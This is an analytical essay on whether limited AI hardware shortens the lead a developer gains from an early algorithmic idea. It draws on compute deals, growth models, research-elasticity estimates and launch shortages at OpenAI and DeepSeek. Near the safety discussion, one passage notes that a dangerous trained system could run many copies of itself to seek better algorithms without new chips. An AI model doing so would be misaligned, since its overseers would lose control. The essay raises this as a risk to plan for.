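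Some of the $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, since the original agreement cost $1.25 billion a month and either side could end it on short notice. Either way, Anthropic got a great deal of capacity within months, in a year when smaller buyers couldn't rent even a small cluster. Its total spending on compute had already risen by about two thirds between the first and second quarters. The world's computing power, growing 2.5-fold a year, rises by about a quarter in three months. Part of the rise in Anthropic's spending came from higher prices, but its computing power was almost certainly growing faster than the rest of the market's.

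#### Research kept its share

Anthropic could also have moved its own machines from research to customers. In the first half of 2026, serving took at most 27% of its compute, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. At the old share, Anthropic would have had about 65% more capacity for paying customers, which is close to how far demand had exceeded its plan after the first quarter. That match is partly a coincidence, and temporary shifts might not appear in the half-year totals. But there is no sign in the totals that Anthropic moved compute from research to customers on a large scale, even though it said that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute.

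Anthropic got far more revenue from each machine instead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that its second-quarter revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute costs were 300% higher. Lower serving costs and customers paying more for better models probably both contributed.

If Anthropic kept two thirds of its compute for R&D while customers were waiting, it must have considered that work very valuable. It is technically easy for a developer to enlarge a training run by taking compute from another research project, but that project may be nearly as promising.

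Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. A lack of compute could also have held sales back. If demand does fall short, Anthropic will have ordered more capacity than its customers need and could use the surplus for research.

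### Whether the field as a whole gains

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it took over computing power from SpaceXAI without adding to the world's total. Bids like Anthropic's also raise rents for everyone else. Someone estimating how fast the whole field can respond to a breakthrough could therefore disregard this deal and others like it.

That objection is right about the amount of hardware, but a head start may need only one company to run the idea. A tenth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 119,000 H100s, or about 2% of the 6.1 million that Epoch AI estimates for the five large developers it tracks. In the example above, that tenth would still double the company's main training run. Total computing power is a poor guide to whether one company can collect enough machines for one run. The field also gains if the new use is worth more than the work it displaces, even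 with the same number of chips.

Several developers can move their own machines to a new use at the same time without having to outbid each other. All five could double their main training runs at once by cutting their own experiments. Renting works best for a company that is the only one seeking more machines or can pay the most. If all five tried to rent another 20% at once, they would need the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s from other owners, most of whose machines would already be under contract.

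A company that rents from a competitor also risks losing the machines when they are most valuable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX can do so particularly quickly once the initial periods of its agreements end in January and March 2027, because either side can then cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI then learned of a technique that made Colossus 1 worth more to its own researchers than the rent, it could have the machines back in about three months.

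## When fixed hardware limits what an earlier idea can deliver

A developer that can rent or reassign machines can start using a new technique almost at once, but its advantage may last only until the technique would have appeared anyway. Researchers have debated this mostly in AI safety, where some fear that publishing a useful technique early brings dangerous systems closer.

### The dispute over publishing safety techniques

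In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which further trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes models easier to control but also more profitable, so critics said the work had sped up AI. Christiano answered that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' profits, and that as it came to matter more, others would have developed it anyway.

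When a commenter concluded that the work must therefore have had no effect either way, Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot". His best guess was that the release of ChatGPT, which used RLHF, had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he gave more weight to the investment and the race between Google and Microsoft that followed.

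In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture criticized Christiano's reasoning. It argued that progress grows exponentially for a while, so a small early step can bring a catastrophe much closer, and that small accelerations would soon add up if every safety researcher excused them this way.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that exponential growth doesn't magnify an early gain. If a discovery is worth one month of the whole field's progress, later milestones come only one month sooner. Conjecture's graph showed a large effect only because its "small" step was worth a third to a half of the time remaining. The same is true of growth faster than exponential, which another commenter asked about, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the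 level already reached, because skipping a month's work then always saves a month.

Christiano thought a lead gained from a better technique would usually shrink. He considered it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Investment, computing hardware, products and the training of new researchers all take time, and a better technique speeds them up by less than the year it gains. This is close to the hardware argument, though hardware is only one of his reasons.

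A little evidence goes against him. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts compared past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. If so, a lead would last. But the commenter called the work "super preliminary", and it had no proper statistics.

Safety researchers have also debated whether to publish measurements of what AI systems can do, since publishing them may attract investment. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano supported sharing them. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people in AI safety about a plan to pay for such measurements. According to her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 25 of the 30 who replied were positive or leaned positive. Cotra expected the work to speed up AI, so the result shows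 that respondents thought the benefits outweighed the harm from faster progress, not that they expected no net speed-up.

### The head-start model

The argument is easier to test with numbers. Effective compute combines hardware and ideas:

E = A × C

Here C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

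Suppose E starts at 1 and doubles every six months through new hardware and other ideas. One additional idea doubles A, and therefore E. If it arrives at month 6, E climbs from 1 to 2 and then jumps to 4. If it arrives at month 0, E jumps to 2 and then climbs to 4 by month 6. After that, E is the same in both cases.

| Level of E | Reached with the early idea | Reached with the late idea | Lead |
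|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | month 0 | month 3.5 | 3.5 months |
| 2 | month 0 | month 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | month 3.5 | month 6 | 2.5 months |
| 4 | month 6 | month 6 | none |
| 8 | month 12 | month 12 | none |

The developer reaches levels between 1 and 4 up to six months sooner, but it reaches every level above 4 on the same date either way. It still keeps whatever it produced in the meantime. Over those six months, its extra effective compute adds up to almost nine months' work by the machines and algorithms it started with.

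The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody else would ever have found the idea or a substitute, every level would come six months sooner for good, as in Shah's example. The lead disappears only because the idea would have arrived at month 6 anyway and because its early arrival changes nothing else in the model.

That second condition has two demanding requirements, which a commenter on Conjecture's post set out. Impressive-looking results must not lead anyone to invest more, and people who use the better systems for longer must not learn anything that leads to further progress.

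Suppose the second fails completely, so that all later algorithmic progress also runs six months ahead while hardware keeps to its schedule. The lead then shrinks but never disappears:

lasting lead = head start × algorithms' share of the doublings in E

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve two- to sixfold (the range given at the start of this reference), algorithms account for 43% to 66% of the doublings. A six-month head start then leaves a lasting lead of 2.6 to 4 months. Christiano's guess of one half falls between 43% and 66%, although he reached it differently.

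AI systems now help with AI research, so better systems could bring some later ideas forward, though it would be extreme for one idea to advance all the others by six months. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in hardware or research staff, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents came out, and they think it is rising. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that progress still depends on more hardware and people.

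### Waiting for machines and ordering more

Now suppose that everything is as in the original example, except that the idea works only on machines that arrive at month 4. The developer has to wait for them, so only two months of the lead remain:

remaining lead = head start − wait for hardware (or zero, if the wait is longer)

Fixed hardware supply limits an early idea most when the idea needs machines that aren't available yet, such as an accelerator with more memory or a data center with faster connections between its chips. If those machines arrive at month 6 or later, the head start is worth nothing.

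The early idea could also lead the developer to order more hardware. If such orders take 24 months, roughly the time TSMC needs to start production at a new fab on a prepared site, the extra hardware arrives at month 24 instead of month 30. The lead that ended at month 6 reappears at month 24, so inelastic supply has only delayed the response.

The second lead may be small. If the order makes the stock of hardware 10% larger, the developer reaches each level of E at most 25 days sooner (six months × log₂ 1.1). Even a large order can add only a small percentage, because the rest of the stock has grown by the time it arrives. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, an order for half as many accelerators as existed at month 0 would add only 8%. To regain the full six months, the order would have to double the stock at month 24.

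The lead would be permanent if the idea made suppliers expand faster. Suppose hardware growth rises from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, starting at month 24 instead of month 30. The early idea gives suppliers six more months of fast growth, which leaves hardware about 10% ahead from then on. Every later milestone then arrives only about three weeks sooner.

This delayed response is a serious objection to the claim that an early idea has no lasting effect. But the objection holds only if the idea causes the orders. TSMC, which doesn't take its customers' requests at face value, might not build more in response to one promising result, and a developer might have placed the same orders anyway because it expected steady progress.

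### Compute-saving and compute-using ideas

The idea described so far doubles E on any number of machines. It is a compute-saving idea, meaning it gives the same result with less hardware. A compute-using idea gives a better result only with more hardware.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent from compute-dependent advances, because the difference affects how well export controls work. Withholding chips could slow a country's AI development considerably if new algorithms need more computing power, but it achieves much less if they don't.

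For a compute-using idea, A grows with C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much past progress was of this kind. Suppose an idea multiplies E by the square root of C, and C starts at 1 and grows 2.5-fold a year. At month 0 the idea adds nothing. By month 6, C has reached 1.58 and the gain is 26%, but by then everyone has the idea. A compute-saving idea that doubled A would have given its owner a 100% gain from the first day.

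A shortage of hardware makes compute-saving ideas more valuable. If a developer with 100,000 accelerators finds a way to do the same work in 20% fewer hours, it frees 20,000 of them. It can then do 25% more work, about what three months of new chips would add at the recent growth rate. The freed machines are worth about $25 million a month at the October 2025 H100 contract price of $1.70 an hour, and $34 million at the March 2026 price of $2.35.

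In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of such savings. More developers can afford to train a model of a given quality, and each developer can train a better model than before. So a compute-saving idea may help a small company catch up with last year's best systems while a large one uses it to move further ahead.

Chain-of-thought prompting is closer to a compute-using idea, because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more calculation per answer. Conjecture says that a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano replied that the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect. If he is right,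 knowing about the technique earlier would have helped little until larger models existed.

#### Cheaper answers that invite more use

When a technique makes AI cheaper to run, customers may use so much more of it that total demand for hardware rises. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the history of computing as a precedent. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, yet spending on computing infrastructure rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000.

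Such a technique is still compute-saving. Suppose it halves the compute needed per answer. With a fixed number of machines, AI companies can immediately give twice as many answers. What happens to hardware prices depends on how much customers respond to cheaper AI:

| Extra use when the price falls 1% | Fall in price needed to sell twice as many answers | Change in revenue per machine |
|---|---|---|
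| 1.5% | 37% | 26% higher |
| 1% | 50% | none |
| 0.5% | 75% | 50% lower |

In the top row, the saving makes each machine more valuable, so companies have a reason to order more machines. Users get the benefit at once, and any additional hardware comes later. In the bottom row, companies could move machines from serving customers to research, where they may be worth more.

#### Methods that need many trial runs

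A method that saves compute once it works may still need a lot of compute to develop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* presents University of Chicago research suggesting that this was true of the largest past advances. A reply to it on LessWrong argued that careful small experiments could, in principle, predict which methods would pay off at large scale.

Trial runs shorten a head start only by the difference between how long the early trials take and how long later ones would take. Suppose a method needs 300,000 accelerator-months of trials and the developer can spare 100,000 accelerators. The trials take three months, so an idea found at month 0 starts to work at month 3. If the idea is instead found at month 6, and the developer can spare 1.58 times as many accelerators by then, the trials take 1.9 months and the method works at month 7.9. Finding the idea six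 months earlier therefore gives a lead of 4.9 months.

The loss is much larger if each trial needs a cluster that doesn't exist yet. If that cluster opens at month 4, the early discoverer can't start the trials until then and loses at least four months of its lead. Whether a developer can run the trials on the machines it has therefore matters more than the number of trials.

### A ceiling on research

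Fixed hardware may also limit how early anyone can find an idea, because researchers need computing power for experiments. Economists often describe such a limit with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on research effort and compute, it is

research output = (½ × effort^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily effort and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage change in the ratio of effort to compute when their relative price changes by 1%. It is a different measure from the price elasticity of supply.

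When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

research output = 2 × effort × compute ÷ (effort + compute)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. If effort rises to 10 while compute stays at 1, output is 20 ÷ 11, or about 1.8. However much effort anyone adds, output can't exceed 2. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Research effort (compute stays at 1) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
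|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If σ is 0.5 and compute doesn't grow, even unlimited researchers can at most double the speed of research, so an idea that is a year of research away can come at most six months early. If σ is 0.8, the maximum speedup is 16 times, and the idea could come more than 11 months early. Both figures give compute a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the maximum speedup at σ = 0.5 would be 10 times.

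*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for the opposite case, in which compute is unlimited and human researchers are the fixed input. With σ at 0.5 and the two inputs equal at the start, unlimited compute also doubles output if AI can do half the research tasks. The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks.

The right value of σ for AI research is very uncertain. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that compute and labor are strong substitutes in one version of its model, but that σ is close to zero in another. The value also affects whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to that scenario.

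An idea that lets experiments use less compute acts like extra research compute, so if it halves the compute every experiment needs, it doubles the ceiling. But AI systems that replace human researchers also need accelerators. If a developer takes those accelerators from experiments, the extra research effort lowers the ceiling on its own output.

### When something irreversible happens during the lead

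A lead of a few months may matter a great deal if it results in something nobody can undo. For example, a company might sign up customers who would be hard to win back, or someone might steal a powerful model. Conjecture worried about the worst case, the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe.

In the head-start model, this objection depends on which level of E is dangerous. If it is 3, the early idea brings forward the date we reach it by 2.5 months. If it is 8, the date doesn't change. Nobody knows the dangerous level, but if it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten doublings of E, there is a 20% chance that it lies between 1 and 4, where the average lead is three months. The expected lead is then 0.6 months, or about 18 days. But there is an 80% chance of no change and a small chance of losing nearly six months, which could be decisive if people needed that time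 to prepare.

The early idea could do harm even if the dangerous level is above 4. If the chance of a serious accident rises with the power of the systems in use, six months at twice the effective compute add risk, and returning to the same path later doesn't remove it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes the related point that faster progress leaves less time for projects that need it, such as technology for verifying how countries use AI chips. In the head-start model, these projects lose time only if they have to finish before E reaches 4 or if the early idea also brings later progress forward.

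The same post criticizes people who expect their work to make AI better at helping with safety research but assume it won't speed up AI in general, on the grounds that large companies have already found all the easy improvements. If easy improvements remain in one area, they may remain in closely related ones too, which is a good reason to doubt that a company would have found a particular technique within six months.

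Christiano also saw a possible benefit in early progress, because he thought safety research becomes much more useful once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Suppose faster progress now takes away a year, but slower progress later gives back half a year. By his reckoning, the two effects cancel out if time later is twice as valuable as time now. In the head-start model, researchers get six months with better systems without the dangerous level arriving any sooner, as long as that level is above 4. When he wrote this in 2023, though, he thought faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

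A shortage of new hardware also does little to contain a dangerous system once someone has trained it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the machines used for training become free when training ends and can then run many copies of the system. Those copies could look for better algorithms without needing any new chips.

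## Evidence on whether new techniques wait for hardware

In the head-start model, an early idea is worth little if it works only on machines that don't exist yet. Researchers have tried to measure how many past ideas had to wait for new machines. Companies' own accounts of their launches since 2024 also give some indication of when they ran short of hardware.

### Gains that grow with scale

By one estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

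Researchers took small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

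Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 10²² calculations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Does it grow with compute? |
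|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | hardly |

The total is about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of it comes from the two sources that grow with compute. With only 10¹⁶ calculations, the total might have been about 20-fold.

These numbers seem to support the claim that ideas wait for hardware, but over a few months the wait costs little. The Transformer's error fell with compute to the power 0.093, and the LSTM's with compute to the power 0.067. With a given budget, the gain from switching therefore grows as

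gain ∝ compute^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = compute^0.39

When researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at that year's compute levels. This gain grows by about 31% with each doubling of the compute budget, and budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, or one doubling every six months. A developer that had the Transformer six months early could therefore have used most of the gain immediately.

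The better balance between model size and data is a clearer case of an idea that needed larger machines. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule saves no compute at a training budget of 10¹⁹ calculations, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. Budgets that grow fourfold a year take about five years to go from 10¹⁹ to 10²², so someone who found the rule while training at 10¹⁹ would have had to wait years for much benefit. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

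#### Reasons to doubt the numbers

The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* made this criticism of an earlier version of the paper, and it still applies. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ held fixed. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

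The study may even understate how many gains depend on scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found this gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² calculations, and the other estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

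Records of existing models can't easily show whether new techniques wait for hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from many models' benchmark scores, had too little data to test whether that progress depends on scale and assumed that it doesn't.

#### Better data

Another possible explanation for the rapid gains is better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues for this, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested it. Patel and Han combined published model recipes with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ calculations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.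 Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, a third of the product of the two separate gains.

Developers can benefit from better data without new machines, at least at this scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones can learn from a wider range of text without wasting much capacity. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at small scale but not when enough compute was available. Finding an improvement of that kind is most valuable before more hardware arrives.

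Patel and Han left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and they used one recipe and one text collection to represent each year. Their results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, since one experiment measured gains at small scale and the other extrapolated to large scale.

#### When an idea becomes easy to notice

Growing compute can also help competitors find an idea. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM on today's compute budgets, so researchers could hardly have missed the Transformer for much longer. At small scale, the advantage might look like noise. If so, hardware growth helps end the discoverer's head start, because others are likely to notice a scale-dependent idea once its gain is large.

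### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The previous section's ceiling on research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more of it per worker. From the size of that shift, they estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, is 2.58. This means that staff can replace compute fairly easily, and that a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research.

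Their other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If researchers need such experiments, their work depends on how many the company can afford, and each has become more expensive as training runs have grown. The estimate is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

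The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of its earlier level, compute per researcher rises 100-fold, and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold.

| | Counting calculations | Counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | a tenth | 100 times higher |
| Number per researcher | 100 times higher | a tenth |
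| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, a 100-fold change is twice as large as a tenfold one, so σ is 2 in one column and 0.5 in the other. The data can't show which column is right. That depends on whether small experiments predict what happens at full scale.

Neither estimate is strong. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the ratio of research compute to training compute, and so the number of large experiments a company can run. In their data, experiments per worker can fall only if the company hires more people. The estimate near zero may depend heavily on that assumption, which Whitfill and Wu say could be badly wrong.

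The higher estimate has a different problem. AI companies may have bought more compute mainly because larger models worked better, and the regression would then wrongly attribute those purchases to falling prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below one implies a ceiling on research speed, but with equal weights on the two inputs, that ceiling would be about 300 times the starting speed.

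No clearer answer had emerged by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month later, leaves experimental compute out of its model.

Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI evidently thought running these tools was worth giving up some experiments, or at least some of the growth in experiments.

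### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more to produce.

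The first reasoning models needed little extra training. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for o1, but DeepSeek has for R1, which it released four months after o1. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that training R1 from its V3 model took about 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it reported for V3 itself. R1's reinforcement learning ran on 512 GPUs for less than two weeks. These figures leave out failed attempts and earlier research, but any large AI company already had enough GPUs for a run of that size. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning.

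Developers then increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning much faster than suppliers could add chips. OpenAI said that o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times the training compute of o1. In July, xAI said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Going from R1's 5% share to an equal split is a 19-fold increase relative to pretraining. The world's supply, growing 2.5-fold a year, would take more than three years to grow that much. xAI didn't have to wait because it used its Memphis cluster, which it had built before reinforcement learning needed so much compute.

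A developer can make that jump only once. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that progress might slow once reinforcement learning has caught up with the available compute. After that, a developer can expand reinforcement learning only by adding machines, improving efficiency or cutting other work.

Hardware may have held the idea back much earlier. A model learns from reinforcement learning only if some of its attempts succeed. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 needs about 100 times as many attempts per success as one that solves one in ten. Millidge argues that the method began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed reasonably often. Those models depended on years of hardware growth and on better data. Forethought finds the evidence for such a threshold in ability suggestive but not conclusive.

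A shortage of machines probably didn't delay the first training runs for reasoning models by much in late 2024, but the same technique might have achieved little in 2020. Serving the models was harder. At launch, OpenAI limited paying ChatGPT users to 30 o1-preview messages a week, though it raised the limit within days.

### Launches without enough machines

Developers have also finished models and then lacked the hardware to offer them to everyone. The explanations below come from the companies themselves. Those for 2025 are mostly from posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and notices from DeepSeek.

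| Launch | Who had to wait | Explanation | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's paid developer access, February 2025 | customers buying more credit | too few servers | nearly three weeks |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers | OpenAI was "out of GPUs" | six days |
| ChatGPT image generation, March 2025 | free users | much more demand than expected | about a week |

In all these cases, the company had already trained the model, so the shortage limited only how widely people could use it. Altman said OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the week after GPT-4.5 came out. Those GPUs ended the wait, but OpenAI must have arranged for them well before the launch, since nobody could have made and installed them in a week.

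OpenAI limited how many images people could generate while it worked on efficiency. Altman also warned in early April that the shortage would delay other releases, so the effect probably lasted longer than a week, but OpenAI hadn't announced original launch dates for those products.

GPT-4.5 also shows how serving costs can limit a model's use after launch. OpenAI described it as very large and expensive to run, and in April 2025 announced that developers would lose access in July. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 instead, which it said performed similarly or better on many tasks at much lower cost. More hardware might have kept GPT-4.5 available for longer, though customers might have preferred the cheaper model anyway.

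Anthropic's shortage in early 2026, described earlier, also mainly affected customers. A developer with a useful technique can start selling it before having enough machines to serve every customer, so a lack of serving capacity makes a head start less valuable but not worthless.

### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that had to work with restricted chips. Its December 2024 report on V3 describes training the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. H800s could do nearly as much arithmetic as H100s but had slower connections between chips.

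DeepSeek's engineers arranged V3's training so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. They used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and compressed the data the model keeps in memory while it reads. V3 also used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Meta reported 30.8 million H100 hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as V3 needed. V3 scored higher on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Some of the difference in chip time came from better data and five more months of public research. Meta had also deliberately chosen a simpler design.

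V3 and R1 show that a company with limited chips can train a strong model and follow a new idea within months. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. DeepSeek did more with the chips it had by using them efficiently, and it could have done even more with a larger cluster.

#### V4 and the wait for Huawei's chips

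DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, about 16 months after V3. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* calls it the company's first new architecture since V3, because R1 and the models after it kept V3's design. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token.

A lack of suitable chips may have delayed DeepSeek's V4. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Reports conflict on which chips it used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips, while Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* (2026) says the company hadn't disclosed its training hardware. The public record therefore doesn't show whether chips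 delayed training, or for how long.

The evidence on serving models is better. DeepSeek said at launch that a shortage of high-end hardware limited how much work V4-Pro could handle. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reported that supply should improve substantially in the second half of 2026 as new Ascend clusters came into use. Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave* adds that DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price sharply then.

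The launch prices are consistent with a shortage. DeepSeek charged 24 yuan per million output tokens for V4-Pro, 12 times its price for the smaller V4-Flash. V4-Pro uses only about 3.8 times as many parameters per token, and computation per token is roughly proportional to that number, so its price per unit of computation was about three times as high. DeepSeek may have set the price high to limit demand, or it may have charged more because the model was better.

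According to *The Nvidia Tax is Real*, a user's post on a Google developer forum, DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in late May. V4-Pro would then cost three times V4-Flash's launch price, which would eliminate the extra charge per unit of calculation. The post attributes the cut to Huawei's hardware but gives no evidence. If the cut happened, either more capacity arrived a little early or DeepSeek had other reasons to lower its price. The shortage at V4-Pro's launch probably lasted at least weeks, and by DeepSeek's forecast it would have lasted months.

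### Ideas that leave no record

All these cases involve techniques that worked. A technique that failed because the experiment was too small usually looks the same as a bad one. Someone who compared the two rules for balancing model size and data at 10¹⁹ calculations would have found no difference and might reasonably have dropped the question. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Companies seldom publish failed experiments, so nobody can count the good ideas they have missed this way. Case studies therefore probably understate how often hardware limits discovery.

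Public explanations for delays can also overstate the role of hardware. A shortage makes a product look popular, and OpenAI was raising money for the Stargate data centers in early 2025, so it had reason to cite one. DeepSeek could use a lack of chips to explain slow service, and its promise of more Ascend capacity supported Huawei's claim to offer an alternative to Nvidia. Altman's explanation for GPT-4.5 is fairly credible because OpenAI made paying subscribers wait and then gave them access when he had said it would. DeepSeek's explanation for V4 is harder to check because only DeepSeek knows how many chips it had.

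Even an honest account from a company doesn't show what it would have done with more hardware. DeepSeek might have released V4 sooner. It might also have put less work into efficiency, which would have left other developers fewer of its methods to copy. OpenAI could have used extra GPUs for research instead of giving GPT-4.5 to Plus subscribers a week earlier.

Experiments inside AI companies would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much staff time and experimental compute each team gets, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Companies could also record when a team asks for machines to test an idea and when it gets them. This would measure the wait directly, including for ideas that later fail.
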